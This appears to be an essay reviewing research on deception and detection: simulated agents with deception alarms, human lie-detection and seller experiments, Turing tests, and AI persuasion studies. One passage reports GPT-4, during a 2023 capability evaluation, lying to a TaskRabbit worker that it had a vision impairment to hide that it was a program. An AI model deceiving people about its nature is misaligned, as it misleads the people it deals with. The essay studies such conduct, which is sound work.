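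If the alarm in the example above goes off after round 4 and the receiver refuses the remaining eight offers of 0.2, it finishes with 1.1 instead of 2.7. The defence therefore leaves the receiver worse off against a deceiver that doesn't know about the alarm, and helps only if the deceiver makes better offers to avoid the refusals.

A deeper sender can do this because it can simulate the receiver, including the alarm. In round 4, it can see that offering 0.3 instead of 0.2 would bring the receiver's total to 1.2 and pass the test. The sender gives up 0.1 and keeps eight more rounds of income available. Since the sender can foresee the threat using the same ability that lets it deceive, the receiver has no reason to keep its alarm secret.

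The threat also has to be credible. A receiver that reconsidered at every offer would accept 0.2, because it would otherwise get nothing, and a sender that foresaw this would ignore the threat. The receiver here follows a fixed rule instead.

The threat's effect depends on the sender's threshold, which is the amount it needs to keep. A sender's gain from a deal is what it keeps minus this threshold. The table shows the most each sender can gain per round if it passes the reward test through all 12 rounds, ignoring the compression test.

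| | Average offer | Gain with threshold 0.1 | Gain with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (0.5, then 0.2) | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Reward test with ω = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Reward test with ω = 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The sender with the higher threshold has little left to gain from the disguise. In the simulations, it engaged with the receiver only when both settings were lenient, which Alon and colleagues treat as evidence of deterrence. The sender with the lower threshold still found the disguise worthwhile. It stayed within the limits until doing so meant making offers that no longer benefited it, and then it set off the alarm.

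### How far a predictable alarm can be exploited

A deceiver that knows the limits can also go right up to them. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2024 version and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the example, a random sender gives the receiver 6 on average over 12 rounds. A deceiver can pass the reward test while giving the receiver as little as 4.6 when ω is 0.1, or 5.4 when ω is 0.3.

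The deceiver can exploit the alarm, but only up to a limit that the receiver sets. Without the alarm, the deceiver in the example gives the receiver 2.7. The receiver's threat to refuse future offers weakens as the game goes on because fewer remain, and it has no force once the receiver has accepted the last one.

The more serious gap is that a perfect imitation passes both tests. It seems that a deceiver can gain without ever departing from typical behaviour, though Alon and colleagues argue that it can't. Suppose the sender with a threshold of 0.1 made truly random offers. It would keep half of the money on average, and the receiver would get what it expected. But a receiver that knew it was facing a threshold sender could have refused until the offers rose, possibly as far as 0.9. The tests protect the income the receiver expects under its false belief, which can be much less than it could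 have earned by knowing the truth.

### The price of false alarms

Alon and colleagues ran the ultimatum game with all 25 combinations of five values of δ and five of ω. They report 50 simulations of each combination, although one caption gives 20. They compare the receiver's average reward per round with 0.1, which they treat as the payoff of an exploited receiver.

| Sender | Receiver without the defence | Receiver with the defence |
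|---|---|---|
| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Better under most settings, and 0.2 at best |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Better only with δ and ω both at 0.1 |
| Really random | 0.5 | About 0.4 under lenient settings, and less under strict ones |

Against the deceiver with the higher threshold, most settings left both sides worse off. The gap between them narrowed because the sender lost income, not because the receiver gained any. Alon and colleagues had earlier described the defence's outcome as "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)", and the possible loss of income deserves as much attention as the greater equity.

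A random sender does badly because it doesn't respond to refusals and can't correct a bad run. The chance of a false alarm during the game was a little under one half with δ and ω both at 0.1, and a false alarm was close to certain with strict settings. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive.

The design of the tests makes false alarms hard to avoid. If the accepted range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, nearly 20 per cent of random senders will fall outside it in each round. With a range from the 30th to the 70th, the figure approaches 60 per cent. Each sender faces two such tests in each of 12 rounds, and a single failure is permanent. A receiver could reduce false alarms by using wider limits in the early rounds or by requiring several failures, but either change would also make a deceiver harder to detect.

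The defence is therefore worth having only where deceivers are common. Even a setting that combined the best result against a deceiver (a gain of 0.1 a round) with the smallest loss from a random sender (also about 0.1) would help overall only if the receiver met more deceivers than random senders. Commercial screening has a similar trade-off between fraud and rejected customers. No setting in the simulations was best against all three senders, and the receiver can't adjust the alarm to a kind of deceiver it has no model of.

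Alon and colleagues suggest several refinements. The agent could learn its settings from experience, or work out how well each type fits instead of passing or failing it. If the two sides can communicate, the receiver could give a warning before it refuses everything.

### Suspicion from reasoning too deeply

The receiver could instead try to reason more deeply than the sender. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* tests this in a similar 12-round ultimatum game, with 20 simulations of each pairing. Its level-2 receiver assumes the sender is either random or a level-1 strategist that may pretend to be random.

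When the sender really is a level-1 strategist, the receiver's extra depth of reasoning helps. The receiver recognises the sender's disguise and adopts its own, refusing low offers as a more demanding receiver would. This leads a sender with a high threshold to offer more.

But the receiver makes two kinds of mistake with simpler partners. The less harmful one is unwarranted suspicion. When the sender is really random, the level-2 receiver suspects a trick and takes about five rounds to accept that there isn't one, compared with two rounds for a level-0 receiver.

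The larger loss comes from simple threshold senders. The level-2 receiver expects a strategist to open with a fairly high offer, so when the opening offer is zero, it concludes that the sender is random and that refusing would be pointless. It then accepts most of the low offers, so the sender never raises them. A level-0 receiver keeps refusing until it is offered at least 0.5. The level-2 receiver never discovers its mistake because it never makes the refusal that would reveal it.

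The alarm might not help this receiver. As Alon and colleagues point out, it checks only for types exactly one level below the agent, so a simpler partner can set it off even though the agent can model that partner. Under a grim trigger, the receiver would then refuse every offer, including the better ones the threshold sender would make in response. Alon and colleagues suggest including all the shallower levels among the known types, which should help with both problems but requires more computation.

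Both papers connect these errors to paranoia. In one, suspicion comes from attributing too much strategy to other people, and in the other, it comes from an overly sensitive alarm, without deep reasoning. Both proposals are based on simulated agents, and neither paper tests them on people. The simulations suggest that noise alone doesn't make an agent suspicious. When all the strategic players chose much more erratically, the level-2 receiver still mistook a random sender for a strategic one, but it attributed the randomness to sloppy play rather than a trick.

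### What the alarm reveals about type and intention

An alarm indicates that the counterparty fits none of the types the receiver knows, but not what the counterparty is or what it plans to do. The cause could be a deceiver, an honest sender on an unlucky run, a simpler partner, or a mistake in the receiver's own assumptions. It could even be generosity, since the reward test has an upper limit. Removing that limit would stop the receiver from punishing generous partners, but in the worked example the two threshold types would then have remained candidates after the first round, because a single offer gives the compression test almost no data.

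Alon and colleagues accept that their model can't reason about a deceiver's intentions. They still describe it as a blueprint for "intention verification", and suggest that a similar check on the output of language models could reveal attempts to manipulate users. That term is too strong, because a deceiver that stays within the limits passes whatever it intends, and a random sender with no intentions can fail.

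The receiver can still limit how far its income falls below what it expects, as long as it deals with the same counterparty many times and the counterparty wants the dealings to continue. Someone buying a single laptop from a stranger lacks this protection because they have no sequence of moves to test and no future purchases to refuse.

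## Experiments with human buyers and sellers

A buyer who deals with an unfamiliar seller only once can still watch the seller's face, ask questions and consider what the seller stands to gain. Economists have measured how much this helps by running experiments in which people can earn money by misleading one another.

### Spotting a lying seller

In *How private is private information?*, Belot and van de Ven (2016) ran a card-selling game with 310 students in Amsterdam. Each seller drew a card from a deck of five red and five black cards and kept its colour secret from the buyers. She had ten seconds face to face with a buyer to recommend "red" or "black", and he privately wrote down his choice. He earned €20 if his choice matched her card, and she earned €20 if he chose red, whatever her card was. Both sides knew these rules, so buyers were aware that a seller with a black card would gain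 by lying. About 89 per cent of the recommendations from black-card sellers were lies.

Belot and van de Ven measure the ability to detect deceit as

D = P(buys red | seller has red) − P(buys red | seller has black)

D is 0 if buyers can't tell honest sellers from liars, however often they choose red, and 1 if they always can. Across the whole experiment, buyers chose red 61 per cent of the time when the card was red and 46 per cent of the time when it was black, so D was 0.15.

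Part of that figure comes from easy cases, because a seller who recommends black against her own interest is almost certainly honest. Among sellers who recommended red, the rates were 62 and 50 per cent, and D was 0.12. D varied with two features of the sale. In half of the rounds, the buyer had another 90 seconds to question the seller. In some sessions, the two colours stood for holiday packages, one clearly better than the other, which gave the seller more to talk about.

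| D among sellers who recommended red | Plain cards | Holiday packages |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 90 seconds of questions | 0.09 | 0.14 |

All four values are significantly above zero, but the differences between them are not significant. Questioning the seller made no measurable difference.

A D of 0.12 means that a buyer facing equal numbers of honest and lying sellers judges 56 per cent of them correctly, 6 points above chance. Psychologists usually find similar accuracy. According to Belot and van de Ven's review, only a small minority of studies report accuracy of 10 points or more above chance. The older studies often told people to lie, paid them nothing for succeeding and allowed no conversation. Correcting those faults doesn't seem to have made people much better at detecting lies.

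The buyers' efforts also earned them little. Overall, they chose correctly 57.5 per cent of the time, which was worth €11.50 a round. A buyer who believed every recommendation would have been right about all the red cards and 11 per cent of the black ones, and would have earned €11.10. The sellers had more at stake, because among those recommending red, an honest seller could expect to earn 24 per cent more than a liar.

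Buyers had some idea of when to trust their judgement. In the quarter of encounters where they felt most confident, D was between 0.16 and 0.29, depending on the version of the game. The experiment forced them to buy one colour or the other, but in an ordinary market buyers could walk away when they were unsure.

This experiment mainly measures an information gap, since the experimenters assigned the roles at random and the seller's only built-in advantage was having seen the card. But it also offers some evidence of a capability gap. Each participant played two sets of ten rounds. Buyers' scores in the first set did not predict their scores in the second (a correlation of 0.02), and the scores varied about as much as they would by luck alone. Sellers who sold more red in the first set tended to do so again in the second (a correlation of 0.24). Among sellers with black cards, there also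 seemed to be more very good and very bad performers than chance would explain. So people may differ in how well they deceive, but hardly at all in how well they detect deception. However, the correlation for sellers includes those who were telling the truth, so some of it may reflect general persuasiveness. Gender, playing poker and people's opinion of their own skill did not predict performance.

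Buyers do badly even though usable clues exist. In *Pinocchio's Pupil* (2010), Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes in the number-reporting game described earlier and calculated that receivers would have earned 16 to 21 per cent more if they could have used the senders' eye movements and pupil size. Belot and van de Ven add that the pupils widened more when the deception was larger. A slow reply can also reveal how close a decision was. In *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (2025), Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich found that bargainers on eBay take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones.

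### What senders intend

In the card game, a seller who recommends red while holding a black card is clearly trying to mislead. A sender's intentions are harder to identify when she might tell the truth hoping not to be believed. In *Who's the deceiver?*, Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024) looked for such senders among 593 Americans recruited online, each paired with a receiver.

The sender knew what two options would pay each of them, and sent one of two fixed messages, saying that option A or option B would earn the receiver more. The receiver knew nothing about the payoffs and chose an option. The better option for the receiver was always the worse one for the sender, by amounts that varied between groups. (Ten points were worth £0.50.)

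| Sender's gain if the receiver chooses wrongly | Receiver's loss | False messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 point | 50.5% |
| 1 point | 10 points | 35.0% |
| 10 points | 10 points | 60.2% |

Senders lied less when a lie cost the receiver more, and more when it earned them more.

An older method, which Sutter introduced in 2009, classifies a sender by both her message and what she says she expects the receiver to choose. A sender who tells the truth but expects the receiver to do the opposite counts as a deceiver. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues suspected that some senders would misreport their expectations to look better, so they added a second game with the same payoffs in which the sender's message alone determined the outcome. A sender who sent the false message in that game showed that she wanted the money.

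| Message in the first game | Did she say she expected the receiver to follow it? | Senders | Deceivers, older method | Deceivers, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 233 | 0 | 56 |
| True | No | 68 | 68 | 41 |
| False | Yes | 223 | 223 | 223 |
| False | No | 69 | 0 | 51 |
| Total | | 593 | 291 (49.1%) | 371 (62.5%) |

The new method removes 27 senders from the count of deceivers because they told the truth in both games and merely doubted that others would trust them. It adds 51 who lied and then claimed they had expected the receiver to ignore the lie, which looks like an excuse.

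The 56 senders in the first row are a less certain case. They told the truth when someone was going to act on it, and sent a false message when nobody could. A person might well feel bound to give honest advice in the first game and see the second as a choice between two sums of money. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues tested another innocent explanation, that these senders were unsure whether receivers would follow them, and found no support for it. But the figure of 62.5 per cent depends on their assumption that a sender's attitude to truth-telling is the same in both games.

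About 87 per cent of receivers followed the message, so a sender who told the truth in order to mislead would usually have steered the receiver to the better option. In those cases the sender intended to deceive, but the receiver formed no false belief and suffered no loss.

Receivers thought that about two thirds of messages were true, when only 51 per cent were. This excess trust did them almost no harm, because they had no other information and would have done no better by guessing. They also could not read the sender's intention, since an honest sender and a devious one could send the same sentence. The researchers needed a questionnaire and a second game to tell the two apart. The experiment studied only a gap in information and did not measure anyone's reasoning ability.

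### When suspicion costs the buyer

The receivers who trusted so readily had not been told that the sender's interests conflicted with theirs. In the Amsterdam card game, where everyone knew about the conflict, buyers followed 56 per cent of recommendations to buy red. *Cynicism in negotiation* (Ert, Creary and Bazerman, 2014) found that such wariness can be excessive.

In Ert and colleagues' game, the seller draws two cards from a deck numbered 1 to 100 and offers both for 100 experimental dollars. The buyer sees only the lower card, and the pair is worth the sum of the two numbers to him. In the rounds they analysed, the lower card was always 40 and the other was equally likely to be anything from 41 to 100, so the pair was worth 110.5 on average. A buyer who wanted to maximise his expected earnings should therefore have bought the cards. He should also have ignored any sales talk, because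 the seller gained from a sale whatever the cards were worth.

In the first study, with 124 Harvard students, 79 per cent of buyers bought from a computer that sent no messages, but only 45 per cent bought from a human seller who had a minute to persuade them by text message. Because the two sellers differed both in being human and in sending messages, the second study, with 172 students, used only human sellers. In that study, 75 per cent of buyers bought without messages and 55 per cent bought with them. The messages, rather than the seller being human, seem to have put buyers off. The evidence from the second study is weaker, because the difference is significant only on a one-tailed test and was much smaller in a further round where the lower card varied.

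Sellers expected the opposite, and 34 of the 44 who could not send messages said they would have liked to. Buyers therefore doubted sellers too much, and sellers overestimated how persuasive they were.

Ert and colleagues argue that the buyers' disbelief was a mistake, because sellers who stated the value of the hidden card told the truth in 90 per cent of cases. But 16 of the 21 sellers who stated a value held cards worth at least the asking price, so they had no reason to lie. Two of the other five lied. Buyers would still have earned about 8 more each, on average, by buying whenever the stated value made the pair worth more than 100, mainly because most of the goods were worth the price. Both sides were told that there were no rules about true or false information, which may also have encouraged suspicion.

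Again, the seller's only advantage was that she had seen a card. The buyers knew the relevant part of her type, which was that she profited from any sale. Knowing this made them more suspicious but did not help them tell which sellers to suspect.

### Misleading with true information

*Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which sellers could not lie. It paired 401 sellers with 401 buyers, all recruited online in the UK, to trade lotteries resembling loot boxes, the random prizes sold in video games. Each lottery offered a 1 per cent chance of a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins and a larger chance of 10 coins, and otherwise paid nothing. It was worth about 4.3 coins on average.

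Some sellers could present only the plain odds. Others had one or both of two options for changing the presentation. The first was to merge the two winning chances, so that the buyer read "30 per cent: either 10 coins or 120 coins". The second was to add the five best results from 400 random draws, which would typically include about four jackpots. The display told buyers how these results had been selected. Sellers with only one option used it a little under 80 per cent of the time, and those with both used at least one 91 per cent of the time.

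| Presentation | Average the buyer would pay | Average chance he gave the jackpot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain odds | 12.7 coins | 4.9% |
| Five best draws added | 16.3 coins | 9.4% |
| Winning chances merged | 20.0 coins | 18.6% |
| Both | 23.1 coins | 21.2% |

When the presentation had both features, buyers were willing to pay nearly twice as much for the same lottery. The increase seems to come from mistaken beliefs rather than a taste for gambling, because the presentation had no significant effect on what buyers would pay once the analysis controlled for their stated beliefs. However, buyers had no financial incentive to report those beliefs accurately.

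Merging the chances creates an information gap by hiding how the total divides between the prizes. A buyer who reads "30 per cent" might reasonably guess 15 per cent for each prize, which is close to what buyers said. His mistake is not asking why the seller merged the figures, though the buyers did not know that the seller had any other way to present the lottery. Adding the best draws leaves the 1 per cent chance on the screen, so buyers who nearly doubled their estimate after seeing the draws made an error of reasoning. The effect of this feature alone on what they would pay was only marginally significant.

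Both presentations are deceptive by Sobel's definition, because the plain odds would have given the buyer more accurate beliefs. They also fit the causal definition if the seller chose them to raise the price the buyer would accept. Many sellers said they chose their presentation because it made the lottery seem more valuable.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues remark that sellers looked sophisticated and buyers naive, although both came from the same pool of people. They compare this with an earlier experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin on whether sellers disclose bad quality. In that experiment, buyers failed to draw the right conclusion from silence, even when participants switched between buying and selling. If the same person can be shrewd as a seller and naive as a buyer, the difference comes from the role rather than the person. An apparent capability gap in a market may then arise because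 the seller has to think about how the buyer will react, while nothing forces the buyer to think about the seller.

The sellers knew that the tricks worked, but their sophistication had limits. With plain odds, they asked for 24 coins on average, almost twice what the average buyer would pay. They also did not know which trick worked better. They charged significantly more when they could show the best draws but not when they could merge the chances, although merging raised buyers' estimates much more.

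### Baseball cards on eBay

Laboratory subjects play for small sums while an experimenter watches. In *Price, Quality and Reputation*, Jin and Kato (2006) instead studied deception in a real market by buying baseball cards on eBay and having professionals grade them.

A card's value depends heavily on its condition, which collectors score from 1 to 10. In July 2001, the guide price for one Ken Griffey Jr. card was $60 at grade 8, $150 at grade 9 and $1,200 at grade 10. Flaws are hard to see without a magnifying glass and even harder to see in a blurry scan. A seller could pay $6 to $20 to have a card graded and sealed in plastic with a serial number, but many sold cards ungraded and described the condition themselves.

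Jin and Kato watched auctions of five well-known cards for seven months in 2001. They then bought ungraded cards, half from sellers who claimed high quality and half from sellers who made modest claims or none. They compared the results with the sellers' eBay ratings, which at the time were the number of trading partners who left positive feedback minus the number who left negative feedback.

| | Claim of high quality | High seller rating |
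|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | Higher | Higher |
| Price if sold | 33–51% higher | No significant difference |
| Risk of no delivery or a counterfeit | Higher | Lower |
| Condition of a genuine card | No better | No better |

Buyers paid a large premium to sellers who sent cards no better than anyone else's and cheated more often. Someone who owned a grade 10 Griffey card could have proved it for at most $20, so buyers should have wondered why the seller hadn't. Jin and Kato conclude that the most likely explanation is that some buyers had wrong beliefs about the whole market, not just a particular seller. The laptop buyer who underestimated how many sellers lie overpaid for the same reason.

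The ratings therefore helped buyers judge a seller's intention, such as whether she would send a genuine card, but not the card's condition. A careful buyer would also have needed grading, because a graded card's serial number proves its condition, though not that the seller will send it.

The ratings were an imperfect guide even to intention. Only about half of transactions produced feedback, and a user could earn points by buying cheap items and then use those points to sell expensive ones. Users could also abandon a bad record by opening a new account. Jin and Kato came across two sellers who followed the generous-then-greedy pattern of the trust game. The sellers built up good ratings, then failed to deliver to a series of buyers, collected more than 20 complaints and disappeared.

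Studies disagree on whether ratings affect prices. Jin and Kato found no effect on prices in completed sales, and they cite a survey of a dozen earlier studies that found no consensus. In *Reputation and adverse selection*, Saeedi (2019) tracked eBay sellers and found that reputation was a major determinant of price differences.

The field study comes closer to examining a capability gap than most of the laboratory work, because its results suggest that sellers who made high claims targeted less experienced buyers. But an inexperienced buyer may reason well and still not know how often such claims are false. Experience includes both knowledge of the market and skill in judging sellers, and the study doesn't separate the two.

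### Whether better reasoners deceive more

The models in the earlier sections predict that people who reason more deeply will deceive those who reason less deeply. There is very little evidence for this among human traders, and nobody seems to have put the separate pieces of it together.

In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked people for their strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for their beliefs about other people's strategies. They classified a substantial fraction of the subjects as reasoning one or two steps deep, and people with higher cognitive ability or more experience tended to reason more deeply. The study doesn't examine who misleads whom.

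Other evidence links deeper reasoning to greater exaggeration. Wang and colleagues found that senders looked at the payoffs in a way that fits a model with a fixed number of reasoning steps. In such a model, however, the size of a sender's exaggeration is one of the main indicators of how deeply she reasons, so a finding that deeper reasoners exaggerate more would be partly true by definition. The eye movements provide some independent support. Brain imaging also suggests that deceivers think about their victims. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015) let participants decide for themselves whether to lie and found activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, an area often associated with reasoning about other minds. This doesn't show that people who are better at such reasoning deceive more often or more successfully.

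The evidence suggests that motives explain who deceives better than ability does. Zhang, Moisan and colleagues (2022), in *Truth-Telling in a Sender–Receiver Game*, had 95 pairs of people play a repeated game and measured how much each person cared about other people's payoffs. Senders who cared more sent fewer deceptive messages, and financial incentives also affected how often senders deceived. Senders didn't change their behaviour after receivers caught them lying, which suggests they weren't carefully managing what receivers believed.

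A direct test would measure each player's depth of reasoning in a separate task, pair players with small and large gaps in depth, and see whether the weaker player's losses grew with the gap. It would also have to give both players the same information, or at least vary the information independently of the gap. In the experiments above, the deceiver nearly always knew something the victim didn't, so the victim's losses could have come from that alone.

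Another limitation of the laboratory games is that they mostly concern lies about facts, such as the colour of a card, whereas someone buying a laptop from a stranger also has to worry about whether the seller will post it. Belot and van de Ven cite a finding by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters that people are less willing to lie about their own actions than about facts they know. If that holds in commerce, a promise to deliver may deserve somewhat more trust than a description of the goods, at least when a person makes it.

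## Telling people from machines, and what it is worth

A laptop buyer can give extra weight to a person's promise only if he knows that a person made it. The most familiar question about a counterparty's type online is whether it is a person or a program. Alan Turing proposed a well-known test for this in 1950, the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which.

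### How well people can tell

Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test with 126 students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each judge had five minutes with a split screen, with a person on one side and a program on the other, and then had to choose the person. Some programs received only a short instruction saying that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others were also given a persona to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

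| Program | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA (a simple 1960s program) | not applicable | 23% |

A judge who couldn't tell the two apart would mistake the program for the human half the time. Judges facing GPT-4.5 with the persona made that mistake more often, so they would have been right more often if they had reversed their choices. Judges took LLaMa for the human 56 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

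The results depend heavily on the persona, the prewritten instructions that tell a model how to pass as human. Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so. This limitation does little to protect a buyer, because a dishonest principal has to write the instructions only once.

Giving judges more time didn't help much either. In a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent, the same as in the shorter test. ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. Most judges made small talk, and they tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a person, though a model can be instructed to show all of these.

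The judges also had two advantages over someone buying a laptop, since they knew that one of the two was a program and had a real person to compare it with. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt, and took real people for people in only 66 per cent. On the measure D that Belot and van de Ven used for card buyers, this is 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16, so these judges were about as bad at telling a program from a person as the card buyers were at telling a liar from an honest seller.

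Using a less widely spoken language doesn't seem to make machines much easier to detect. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish would make the imitation harder, but judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the result is also compatible with judges being right as much as two thirds of the time. Judges did better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly labelled 84 per cent of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine, and 70 per cent of those between two people.

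The buyer could hand the question to another program, but language models from about mid-2025 were poor judges. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes a study at Université Paris Cité in which seven such models each put up to ten questions to a hidden partner. They recognised 123 of 140 real people, but they called almost everyone a person. They caught only 3 of 49 programs that had minimal instructions to act human, and none of those with a detailed persona. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) claims that newer models can identify the author from a single text. If that also holds for programs trying to pass as people, software could detect programs that human judges miss.

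### The worker who asked

The conditions of the test make a famous case from 2023 less dramatic than the usual story of a machine that tricked a person into helping it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, was testing whether GPT-4 could survive and spread on its own. Cox notes in *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* that the version it tested was not the one OpenAI released.

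According to the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, the prompt told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep programs out. Its task was to hire someone to open an account for it with 2Captcha, which solves the puzzles for a fee. The prompt gave it a debit card, the fake name "Mary Brown", and an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model couldn't use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked what it asked for and described the results in text.

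The model offered $20 and the worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to pass the problem to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model sent him one, which he solved, and the site presented a second. He then asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, and it told him that it had a vision impairment. He solved the second CAPTCHA too, but it expired before the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

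The statement about eyesight was a lie. The published part of the prompt did not tell the model to deny being a program, although the fake name suggested that it should, and the Alignment Research Center has not released the full wording. It's unclear how much the lie achieved, because the worker had already solved one CAPTCHA without an explanation and might have solved the next one anyway. He suffered no obvious loss, since he received his fee, a 10 per cent tip and a five-star review. The lie also didn't require much capability, because almost anyone could have thought of it.

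The worker asked whether the client was a person or a machine. Asking about the client's intentions, such as what the account was for, might have been more useful, because a person who hires strangers to get past CAPTCHAs is not obviously more trustworthy than a program that does.

### When a true label lowers cooperation

Truthfully labelling every program, so that people know whether they face a person or a machine, can still leave people worse off, as Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with either another person or S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Some players received a true label for their partner and others a false one.

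| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was a person | 170 players | 180 players |
| Partner was a bot | 160 players | 188 players |

The bots got their partners to cooperate slightly more often than people did, 46 per cent of the time compared with 41 per cent, mostly because cooperation between people declined over the game. But players cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, including people falsely labelled as bots. This difference wasn't significant in the first round but was by the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far.

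Bots received about ten percentage points less cooperation when they were disclosed as bots. A bot that passed as a person did better than a real person, while one truthfully labelled as a bot did worse, at least until cooperation between people had declined to the same level. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 players that they were dealing with a bot and that people do better when they treat bots as human, but this made essentially no difference.

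A true label can hurt both sides if it leads a player to defect. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are the ones used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector with 0 for the other). Suppose also that the program cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for good, which is stricter than S++. Over 50 rounds, a player who always cooperates earns 150, and so does the program. A player who always defects earns 5 + 49 = 54, and the program earns 49.

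Defecting throughout would make sense if the program ignored what the player did. Cooperating with a program that always defected would only lose points, and defecting against one that always cooperated would earn 5 points every round. So a player who is correctly told that the partner is a bot can still wrongly conclude that it won't respond. Being unsure whether it responds wouldn't justify defecting throughout, because one round of cooperation to test it would lose 1 point if it always defected, compared with a possible gain of 96. Prejudice may not be the only cause, however. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite evidence that people break promises to computers more easily than promises to people, so some players may have cared less about what a bot earned.

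The bots' learning then made matters worse. S++ keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, and it becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as that estimate falls. The estimate fell over the game with all human partners, but it fell further when the bot was truthfully labeled.

The evidence that players lost money is less direct than the evidence that they cooperated less. Players who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58), but a cooperative partner raises both cooperation and earnings, which may explain some of the correlation.

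A bot labelled "human" deceives its partner under Sobel's definition, because the true label was available. But the deception wasn't damaging if it left the partner better off, as it may have done. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might therefore accept it in some settings. A machine can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy beforehand. In a response reported by Nature Middle East (2019), Mittelstadt would prefer people to have a default right to know they are dealing with a machine, at least where the interaction could harm them.

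The experiment provides little evidence about bots designed to exploit people, because S++ was built to reach cooperation. The same suspicion might have saved investors money against the greedy trustee that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on human choices, but the label doesn't distinguish between the two programs.

### Machine identity as a sign of skill

A label could still be useful if it revealed a capability gap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a label might do so. The study covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a program.

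In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how much more agreement rose after these discussions than after a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
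| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them. No individual in the tournament, debating or ordinary groups had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

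In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It sent 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

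All of this is persuasion, which need not involve deception. The researchers told the AI to persuade with information, and true information can change someone's mind or move them to donate. Its inaccurate claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. The study therefore shows a capability gap, but not that the stronger party used it to deceive.

The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These findings suggest that a stronger party who wanted to deceive would meet little resistance.

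The effects mostly faded. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters for political persuasion, but it wouldn't help a buyer who had already paid for something like a laptop.

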